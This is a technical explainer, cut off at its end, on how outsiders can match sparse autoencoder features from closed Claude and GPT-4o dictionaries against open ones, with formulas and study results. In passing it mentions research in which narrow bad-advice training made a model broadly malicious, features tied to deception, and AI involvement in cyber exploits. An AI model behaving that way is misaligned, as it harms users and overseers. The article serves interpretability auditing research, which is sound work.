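# Matching sparse autoencoder features when one model's dictionary is closed

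## What outsiders can see of a closed feature dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts people can understand. Each part is a *feature*, a unit that becomes active on some kinds of text and stays at zero on the rest. One feature might be active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on faulty code. An SAE's *dictionary* is the set of features it has learned and the numbers used to compute them.

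Anyone can download an open dictionary and the language model it belongs to, and run any text through both. When a dictionary is closed, the company that owns the model publishes only descriptions and examples of some features. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o both have closed dictionaries. Several of the features these companies have described concern deception, bias or malicious behaviour, so outsiders have reason to ask whether the same features turn up in models they can inspect. To find out, they have to match the published descriptions and examples against a complete open dictionary. How well that can work depends first on what the company has published.

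### Activations, features and the SAE formulas

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A list of D numbers is a point in a D-dimensional space, and a feature's "direction" is a direction in that space. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet work on the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

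A single number in a model's activations seldom stands for anything recognisable. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses about how models represent concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that a model fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If both are right, the activations on any token are roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and an SAE is a way of finding that set.

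It has two halves. The encoder computes how strongly each feature fires on an activation vector **x**:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the list of encoder weights for feature *i*, and $a_i$ is a single number called a bias. An operation called ReLU takes the larger of zero and the result, so negative values become zero. For example, in an invented model with three dimensions, a feature might have encoder weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a bias of −1. On the activations (2, 1, 1), the weighted sum is 2, and adding the bias gives 1, so the feature fires with strength 1. On (0.5, 3, 0.5), the weighted sum is 0.7, and adding the bias gives −0.3, so the feature does not fire.

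The decoder then rebuilds the activations from whichever features fired:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{c} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

The result **r** is the rebuilt version of **x**, F is the number of features, **c** is another bias, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that feature *i* contributes. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small, on average over the tokens of the training text:

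$$|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + f_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + f_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises total feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on most tokens, and λ sets the balance between the terms. Each $f_i$ is multiplied by the length of its decoder vector because an SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. For the same reason, the "feature activation" that Anthropic reports is $f_i$ times that length.

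Outsiders don't know most of these values when a dictionary is closed. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they know F and that Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5. They don't have the encoder weights, the decoder directions or any of the biases. They also can't compute **x** without the language model's own weights, so even a leaked encoder would be of little use by itself. The paper gives no value for D, which would reveal something about the model's size. For $f_i$, outsiders can see only how strongly a feature fired on particular tokens of particular excerpts, which the paper shows as shades of orange.

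### What Anthropic published for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the layer halfway through the model, where the team expected to find abstract features. They have 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features (1M, 4M and 34M). Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens. By that count, 2% of the 1M dictionary, 35% of the 4M and 65% of the 34M were dead, which leaves about 12 million working features in the largest. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features are active, and their sum accounts for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries do not capture whatever the model represents in the remainder, so neither Anthropic nor outsiders can use them to study it.

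The paper says it withholds some details for "both safety and competitive reasons". It omits the model's size, removes the units from certain plots, and displays its examples with a simplified tokenizer instead of the real one. The highlighted pieces of text are therefore not necessarily the pieces Claude processed, which makes it harder to compare two features token by token.

Labels are the least informative part of the published material. Besides the features it discusses at length, the paper lists many more that might matter for safety, each with an identifying number and a short description. Claude wrote most of these descriptions, and people wrote the rest. A few overlap almost completely, so they don't identify a single feature even within their own dictionary. For example, the 34M dictionary has one feature for "Biological weapons, viruses, and bioweapons", another for mentions of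 biological weapons and bioterrorism, and a third for discussion of the threat such weapons pose.

For the features it presents most prominently, the paper shows representative excerpts from the 20 texts that activate each one most strongly. Clicking a feature's number brings up a larger set, which includes random samples from "buckets" spaced evenly between the feature's maximum activation and zero. The texts come from The Pile (without its books section) and Common Crawl, two widely used public collections, so an outsider can often find the originals. Two gaps matter for matching. The bucket samples show what weak firing looks like but not how common it is, because rare strong activations and common weak ones get similar space. The examples also include only texts on which the feature fired, so they leave out any that mention the concept without activating the feature.

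The gap is serious because a good match needs two properties. *Specificity* is how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires, and *sensitivity* is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present. To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high for all four features, while weak ones scored lower. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The team chose those four features because they were easy to interpret, so the scores don't show how specific the average feature is. The paper gives much less evidence on sensitivity. Its main check was that the bridge feature was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's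 Wikipedia article in several languages, and the team says it had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously.

The excerpts also contain none of the "Human:/Assistant:" conversations on which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude. One feature fires especially robustly on such conversations, but in ordinary web text it appears to represent dialogue and the idea of an assistant. The excerpts for the paper's feature of that name come from sources such as a job interview and a scripted game character. Someone working from them would look for a feature about people talking and might never test it on a chatbot prompt.

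Anthropic also published interactive maps of each dictionary's neighbourhoods. Two features are neighbours if their decoder directions have a high cosine similarity, meaning that they point nearly the same way. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite lie farther away, and those for tourist sites in France and Scotland lie farther still. The maps are the only view outsiders get of the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$. They show which features lie close together but not the coordinates of any feature, so outsiders can't directly compare a Claude direction with one from another model.

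Finally, outsiders can see the steering demonstrations. The researchers hold one feature at a chosen value on every token while the model runs, leave the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, and record what the model writes. They give the strengths as multiples of the feature's maximum observed activation, mostly between −10 and 10. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tends to repeat a single token forever. The paper prints a modest number of prompts with their steered replies, the best known being Claude's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge. It doesn't give the maximum as an absolute number, so outsiders can't exactly reproduce a strength such as "ten times maximum".

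### OpenAI's dictionaries

OpenAI's record is broadly similar. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues there described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. They released their training code, SAEs for the much smaller open model GPT-2, and a web page for viewing features, but not the GPT-4 dictionary's weights.

The main account of GPT-4o's dictionary is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which investigates why training the model on narrow bad advice makes it malicious in general. The dictionary has 2.1 million features (the paper calls them latents) and, like Anthropic's, covers the middle layer. The researchers trained it on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data and applied it to the finished chat model. They shortlisted the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, steered with each, and kept the 10 that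 most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Outsiders can therefore learn about roughly one feature in 200,000 in any detail, and those ten were selected for their unusually strong effect on one behaviour.

The paper's material on these features is in some ways better suited to matching than Anthropic's. The top-activating examples come from open datasets that include chat logs as well as web text, which fills the gap just described. Wang and colleagues interpreted them partly by hand and partly with OpenAI's o3 model. For each feature, they also list the vocabulary tokens whose output vectors align best with the feature's decoder direction. The feature would push the model towards these tokens if its direction went straight to the output, but it sits in a middle layer, so the list only hints at its effect. For steering, the paper plots misalignment against steering strength instead of giving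 a handful of transcripts. It measures strength in units of the typical activation size in the layer, while Anthropic uses the feature's maximum activation, so the two numbers cannot be compared.

### The open dictionaries on the other side

On the open side the difficulty is choosing. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the line of large public suites back to Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind built for its Gemma 2 models. The main ones that a matcher would turn to now are these:

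- **Gemma Scope 2**, also from Google DeepMind, covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 16,000 features up to about a million.
- **Llama Scope** covers every layer and sublayer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of roughly 32,000 and 128,000 features.
- **Qwen-Scope** does a similar job for Alibaba's Qwen3 family.
- **Qwen3-Instruct SAE**, from He and colleagues themselves, covers the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the smallest, the dictionaries have 16,000 and 65,000 features. The paper promised the weights "in the coming months", so when it appeared this suite was open only in intention.
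- **Goodfire's SAEs** for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B have 65,536 features each. The company trained them on one layer of each model.

Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts many such dictionaries, including ones for Llama and Qwen models. Visitors can browse the features, with their labels and examples, before downloading anything.

None of these suites closely resembles Anthropic's dictionaries, and the most obvious difference is size. The 34M dictionary has some 180 times as many working features as a 65,000-feature dictionary has in total. Size affects which concepts get a feature. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary has an even chance of containing a feature for a concept when the concept's frequency in the training text is slightly below one over the number of working features. For the 34M dictionary, that is somewhat rarer than once in 12 million tokens. If the same rule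 held for a dictionary of 65,000 (a large extrapolation from three dictionaries on one model), a concept would need to appear about once in 65,000 tokens to have an even chance, and few individual bridges are mentioned that often. A larger dictionary also tends to divide a smaller one's features into several narrower ones, which is known as *feature splitting*. A single "San Francisco" feature in Anthropic's 1M dictionary becomes two in the 4M and eleven in the 34M, so the nearest open counterpart of a narrow Claude feature may well be a broad one.

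There are quieter differences too. He and colleagues train on educational web pages, and replace the plain ReLU with a variant called JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it clears a threshold learned for that feature:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A feature of this type has no faint activations to compare with those in Anthropic's samples, and their absence may be due to the threshold rather than the language model. The researchers also aimed for 80 or 160 active features per token in the 1.7B model, well under Anthropic's ceiling of 300. They trained SAEs at three sites in each of that model's 28 layers, which gives 84 places to look for a single Claude feature in that model alone, and a search that wide will nearly always find something that looks like a match.

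### Three grades of match

"The same feature" can refer to any of three grades of match, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

Two features match in *topic* if one description, such as "immune disease", fits both. They match in *firing pattern* if, over a large and varied body of text, they are active on the same passages and inactive on the rest, and their activations rise and fall together. They match in *effect* if forcing each one up or down changes its own model's output in the same way across many prompts.

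A match in topic is by far the weakest kind, since dozens of features in one dictionary can share a topic. Effect and firing pattern are separate facts about a feature, and a match in effect does not establish a match in firing pattern, so effect should not be ranked above firing pattern. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function. On two example prompts, they removed features one at a time and measured how much the model's answer changed. The correlation between that change and how strongly each feature had been firing was 0.12. A gradient-based estimate of each feature's influence correlated with the change at about 0.81, but computing it requires the model's weights. Two prompts are a small sample, but the result does not support inferring effects from activations.

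A short research note in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* is titled "Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior". The title also suggests that the information useful for predicting a feature's effect is in its connections to later parts of the network, which outsiders can't see in a closed model.

The published evidence bears on the three grades very unevenly.

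| Published evidence | Same topic | Same firing pattern | Same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Yes | No | No |
| Top-activating excerpts | Yes | Only for the strongest firing | No |
| Random samples by activation level | Yes | In part; silent texts are missing | No |
| Map of neighbouring features | Yes, through the company a feature keeps | No | No |
| Vocabulary tokens (GPT-4o) | Sometimes | No | A hint |
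| Steering transcripts or curves | Sometimes | No | Yes, for the prompts and behaviours tested |

Closing a dictionary limits firing-pattern matching the most. Researchers can test this grade most directly when both dictionaries are open, but closed dictionaries supply only fragments of the evidence for it. Researchers also shouldn't expect a perfect score, because even an SAE retrained on the same model from a different random start recovers only a fraction of the same features. This fraction is called *seed-to-seed agreement*.

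### How publication is changing

The Claude 3 Sonnet release came out of a research programme that is no longer the main work of Anthropic's interpretability group. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the group had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the year before the update, it moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The group now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and also does some basic science.

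Lindsey gives two main reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Claude and other AI systems have also been involved in incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, that someone has to investigate and explain in public.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith and seven colleagues, described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly and judging progress by experiment.

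People investigating an incident need the few internal signals that explain it and have little use for a browsable map of millions of features. New accounts of closed models may therefore describe fewer features for outsiders to match, chosen for their part in some bad behaviour, as OpenAI's ten were. This is a guess about incentives, and Anthropic has not given up SAEs. The June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates* presents a variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

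Some of the newer evidence may be prose descriptions instead of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in prose and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It published the training code and working versions for popular open models, but for Claude itself it published case studies. A description can mention several concepts at once and has no numbered unit behind it, so nothing in it corresponds one-to-one with an entry in an open dictionary.

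## How features are compared when both dictionaries are open

Matching is imperfect even when both dictionaries are open. Outsiders studying Claude or GPT-4o must rely on published descriptions and examples, and the best they could expect is to equal the scores researchers reach with full access. Those scores are therefore the standard for judging outsiders' methods.

There are two main ways to compare features. Activation correlation measures whether two features fire on the same text, and it works across models. Direction matching measures how closely their directions align, so it only works within one model's activation space. Two models may have different numbers of dimensions, and even if they don't, the tenth dimension of one doesn't correspond to the tenth dimension of the other.

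### Activation correlation

To correlate two features, researchers run a sample of text through both models and record two lists of numbers. Write $f_i(t)$ for the activation of feature *i* in the first dictionary on token *t*, and $g_j(t)$ for that of feature *j* in the second. The Pearson correlation between them is:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \big(f_i(t)-\bar f_i\big)\big(g_j(t)-\bar g_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_i(t)-\bar f_i\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t \big(g_j(t)-\bar g_j\big)^2}}$$

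The bars mark averages over all tokens. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Rescaling either feature's activations doesn't change the correlation, which is useful because different models' activations have different scales. Most features are inactive on nearly all tokens, so the correlation depends mainly on how often the two features fire on the same tokens. If two features each fire at full strength on 100 tokens in a million, and 70 of those tokens are the same, their correlation is about 0.7.

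In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used this measure on two small models with different designs. Pythia-160M is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and Mamba-130M is a state space model, which carries information forward in a running state. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they kept the highest correlation with any Mamba feature across all 24 layers, and these correlations averaged 0.681.

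The average of 0.681 means little without a comparison, because the best of some 590,000 candidates will look fairly good by luck. The researchers therefore ran three more searches. The average had less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.196 against random dictionaries with the same number of features and the same sparsity. It was 0.725 against a second Pythia model trained from a different random start, and 0.806 against a second set of SAEs trained on the *same* Pythia model. About three-fifths of the gap between 0.681 and a perfect score of 1 is therefore present even when the language model stays the same.

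Wang, Ge and colleagues noticed that one pair of features could correlate more highly than another without being closer in meaning, because a feature's complexity also affects its score. To cancel this effect, they suggest taking a Pythia feature's score against Mamba and subtracting the score the same feature gets against a second Pythia. The difference is within 0.05 of zero for more than 60% of Pythia's features, so the change of architecture made almost no difference for most of them. Matched features also tend to lie at the same relative depth. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually has its best match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Someone looking for a match to a feature from the middle of Claude therefore has some reason to start in the middle of an open model.

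### Comparing the geometry of matched features

Correlation can show that two features fire together, but a researcher may also want to know whether the two dictionaries are arranged alike, for example whether the features for months are related to each other in the same way in both. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested this in two stages in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*.

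They first paired each feature in one model with its most highly correlated feature in the other. They then dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding, and pairs with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens. They also dropped cases in which several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

The second stage compares the decoder directions of the surviving pairs. Put the directions from one model in the rows of a matrix **X** and those of their partners in the same rows of **Y**. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to its main directions of variation, $\mathbf{U}_X$ and $\mathbf{U}_Y$. It then looks for the weightings **a** and **b** that make the two sides agree best:

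$$\max_{\mathbf{a},\,\mathbf{b}}\; \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathbf{U}_X\mathbf{a},\; \mathbf{U}_Y\mathbf{b}\big)$$

SVCCA then searches for further pairs of weightings, and its score is the average of the highest correlations. Rotating either space leaves the score unchanged, so the two models can use unrelated axes. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a stricter comparison. It lists the distance $|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j|$ between each pair of features in one model, does the same in the other, and correlates the rankings of the two lists.

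For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for randomly paired features. The RSA score was only 0.195, against 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance. The two sets of features share a good deal of structure after a suitable linear transformation, but the distances between individual features agree only weakly. For layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, two closely related models, only 7% of pairs passed the filters and the SVCCA score was 0.3.

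Lan and colleagues also compared small groups of features that share a theme. The 24 pairs of emotion features in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the same features were shuffled into different pairs. Country features also scored significantly higher than shuffled pairs in the Pythia models. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 21 pairs of country features scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Shuffled pairs score higher when the group is small, so a high SVCCA score for a few dozen features needs to be compared with a shuffled baseline for that group.

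These scores describe a selected minority of features, and one selection step, dropping the punctuation pairs, reportedly raised them significantly. The Gemma comparisons also used only 22,500 tokens, too few for a rare feature to fire often. Features that fire on the same tokens don't necessarily have similar geometry, and some sets of pairs had an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of about 0.03.

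Both research groups compared models with the same tokenizer, because the correlation requires the two lists of activations to line up token by token. Anthropic's published examples use a simplified tokenizer, so an exact version of this comparison isn't possible for Claude.

### Direction matching and seed-to-seed agreement

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model describe the same activation space, so researchers can compare their directions immediately. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

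$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}'_j}{|\mathbf{d}_i|\,|\mathbf{d}'_j|}$$

The cosine similarity of two features is 1 if their directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions would rarely meet this threshold, because they are nearly always close to a right angle.

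Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a one-to-one version of this test. The order of the features in an SAE is arbitrary, so they used a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing π with the highest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_i \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i,\,\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initialization. Their features were paired twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder weights. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

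Only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary trained on part of Llama 3 8B recurred in the second run, compared with 42% for a dictionary of about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M. Taking each feature's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, without requiring one-to-one matches, gave almost the same result, so the one-to-one rule does not explain these low figures. Adding more runs increased the share of features with a counterpart only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

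Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each feature and then use it to guess which excerpts the feature would fire on. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court case citations, and predictions based on its description were 86.5% accurate. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words. The researchers picked this example for its contrast. Evidently, a clear description doesn't prove that a feature would appear again in another run, although features that recurred in more runs scored better on average.

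If two training runs on the same model can produce dictionaries that disagree on most of their features, failing to find a feature's counterpart in another model's dictionary is weak evidence that the models differ. When a search of an open dictionary finds no match for a Claude feature, the open model may not represent the concept, or the dictionary may be too small to include it. The model may also represent the concept, but this training run may have divided up the activations differently. Anthropic's dictionaries also come from particular runs, so some published features might disappear if the company retrained them. Outsiders can't check which ones, because they would have to train on Claude's activations.

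Some positive results need to be checked for shared random seeds. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's team told them every SAE in the original Gemma Scope suite started from the same seed. This probably helped earlier work that matched features between neighbouring layers in that suite.

### Which features recur

An average recurrence rate gives no hint of which features are reliable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature in one of them recurred in the other 95:

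$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a feature at cosine} \ge 0.7 \text{ to feature } i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller, unstable group recurred in almost none. The unstable features fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and responded more to surface patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

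Outsiders can use that result because they have the feature descriptions. It comes from a small model, so the accuracy may not carry over to Claude, but it suggests that a Claude feature described as a broad idea is a better candidate for matching than one described as a fragment of spelling.

As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Similarly, two people can draw different pairs of axes on a sheet of paper and still describe the same sheet. A closed feature of this kind might correspond to a mixture of several open features but to no single one, and a search for a single best match would miss the correspondence.

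Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions depended mostly on stable features. When they removed unstable features, both suffered little, even though they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The most influential features in a dictionary may therefore be the safest to match.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by importance, measured by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each feature to zero. In five of their ten models, only 5–11% of the top 50 features recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary. Across all features, importance and recurrence still had a weak positive correlation, so the low recurrence was confined to a small group at the top of the ranking.

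They traced it to massive activations, which are enormous values in a few dimensions on a few tokens. These values can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variation along a single direction. An SAE must rebuild that direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways. For example, suppose an SAE has to rebuild the point (6, 0) in a two-dimensional space. It could use one feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 6, or two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activation 5, whose vertical parts cancel. Many recent SAEs are TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and don't penalise the size of their activations. Both solutions are therefore acceptable, and different runs arrive at different ones. A penalty on total activation favours the single feature, because its activation of 6 is less than the pair's total of 10.

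Their remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, agreement on the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The change was even larger for *crosscoders*, which learn one dictionary for two sets of activations and are often used to compare models. Agreement between crosscoder runs on the top 50 rose from 3–4% to 83–93%.

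This removes one serious objection to comparisons that rely on a dictionary's most important features, but it doesn't solve the general problem, because agreement across the whole crosscoder dictionary barely changed. In one of the four tests, it went from 66.8% to 67.2%. All four tests also used activations from a single model, Pythia-1.4B, such as from two layers or two stages of training, so they show that the crosscoders became more repeatable, but not that two different language models have the same features.

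The fault may be minor for Claude 3 Sonnet. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on activation size had top-50 agreement of 95–100% in every model Delisle and Tan tested, and Anthropic's dictionaries are of that general type. Someone using an open TopK dictionary can avoid most of the problem without retraining by excluding the few features partly aligned with the dominant direction (under 4% of the working features). When Delisle and Tan did this, 77.5–96% of the 50 most important remaining features recurred.

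#### Crowding and training data

Training an SAE many times to find its stable features takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability in a single run. The best single sign was *neighbour crowding*, a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. For a randomly chosen pair of one stable and one unstable feature, crowding ranked the stable one higher 81.6% of the time. Firing frequency did so 61.0% of the time, and a combination of six such statistics did so 86.9% of the time.

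Features in crowded regions matched across runs more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because every run would have to find an isolated direction but could choose differently in a crowded region. Since a feature in a crowded region can reach a cosine of 0.7 with a neighbour of its true counterpart, they also checked the matches by correlating activations. Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a median of 0.03 or less. This is good evidence that the matches were real, at least in the small models they used.

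Outsiders can't calculate crowding for a Claude feature because they don't have the cosines. Anthropic could publish the crowding as one number per feature without revealing any direction.

Training on more data can also make SAE features more repeatable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that an SAE's features are repeatable. Lim and colleagues found that agreement between seeds rose with training when the SAE kept 64 or 128 active features per token, but stayed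 near zero with 256, even after a billion tokens.

Published rates of seed-to-seed agreement therefore depend heavily on the model, the SAE and the matching rule:

| Source | Model and dictionary | Rule for a match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, about 32,000 features | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 42% |
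| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Decoder, nearest neighbour | About 75% |
| Delisle and Tan | Five models, 3,072 to 16,384 features | Decoder, nearest neighbour | 47–63% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192 features, 64 active per token | Decoder, match in both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | The same, with 256 active per token | Decoder, match in both other runs | 3% |

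It is hard to say how much agreement Anthropic's dictionaries would show. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement is higher for ReLU SAEs and for longer training, and lower for larger dictionaries. Anthropic's are ReLU SAEs, but the largest has 34 million features, far more than any dictionary in the table.

A high cosine similarity also doesn't show that two matched features do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends testing whether matched features have the same effect on the model's output and reporting how many pairs pass. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

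### Training one dictionary for several models

Separately trained dictionaries may divide up activations differently. One way to avoid this is to train a single dictionary on several models at once. Each feature then has the same number in every model, so features don't need to be matched afterwards. Three projects from 2026 do this in different ways, and each has a procedure for adding a new model later.

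#### SharedSAE

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. These models have different tokenizers, so the method first cuts each text into stretches that end at a token boundary in all four. Every model *m* has its own encoder, which produces a list of feature activations $\mathbf{a}_m$ for each stretch. During training, a single choice of active features then applies to all the models:

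$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m \frac{\mathbf{a}_m}{|\mathbf{a}_m|}\Big)$$

The division prevents the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice. In half the training steps, one randomly selected model determines *I* alone, so the dictionary also works when only one model is running. The loss measures how well each model's features rebuild that model's activations and those of the other three.

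When used with one model at a time, the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. Its features' activations correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate SAEs matched afterwards. The features' effects agreed less well across models. For labelled features, scores for how they relate to the model's input and output correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48, respectively, so Ognev and colleagues describe the functional alignment as partial.

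Adding a new model involves freezing the dictionary and training a new encoder, decoder and set of biases on that model's activations. When each of the four models was held out in turn and then added this way, the result explained about 98% as much variance as a separate SAE for that model.

These figures can't simply replace the lower ones from matching separate dictionaries, because training pushes the models towards the same features. Correlation in a shared dictionary shows that a common description of the models is possible, but not that they would have produced the same features independently. The held-out tests provide stronger but incomplete evidence, since the new encoder also learns from the features that the original models selected.

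#### The universal activation interface

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, train a shared activation space of 3,072 dimensions instead of a shared dictionary. Each model has one linear adapter that maps its activations into this space and another that maps them back. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of both a model's own activations and other models' activations on the same text. It also pulls together points in the shared space that represent the same text.

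With this space fixed, the researchers trained a single SAE of 32,768 features on activations from four models. On each piece of text, they compared the 32 features active for one model with the 32 active for another. The overlap, which is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across the two sets, was about 0.6. About 24 of the 32 features were therefore the same, while almost none would match by chance. The researchers added OLMo-2-7B only after fixing the space and did not use it to train the SAE, but its overlap with the other models was just as high.

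Adding a model requires its activations on text that the other models have also processed. About 10,000 text positions were enough, and the model's owner would not need to label any of them. However, the researchers had screened their main models. They kept a candidate only if a linear map from its activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B could identify the right text among 4,096 texts more than half the time. Candidates scored either at least 90% or at most 5%. The overlap of 0.6 therefore applies to models already known to be compatible, and nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run the screen on Claude or GPT-4o.

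#### Reference feature atlases

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, had auditing in mind. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on a panel of four open models with 7–9 billion parameters. Its encoder takes the activations of all four at once, $\mathbf{h}_1$ to $\mathbf{h}_4$, and each model has its own decoder. To add a target model, they run the same text through the panel and the target, and fit only a linear decoder $\mathbf{D}_\star$ that predicts the target's activations from the panel's features:

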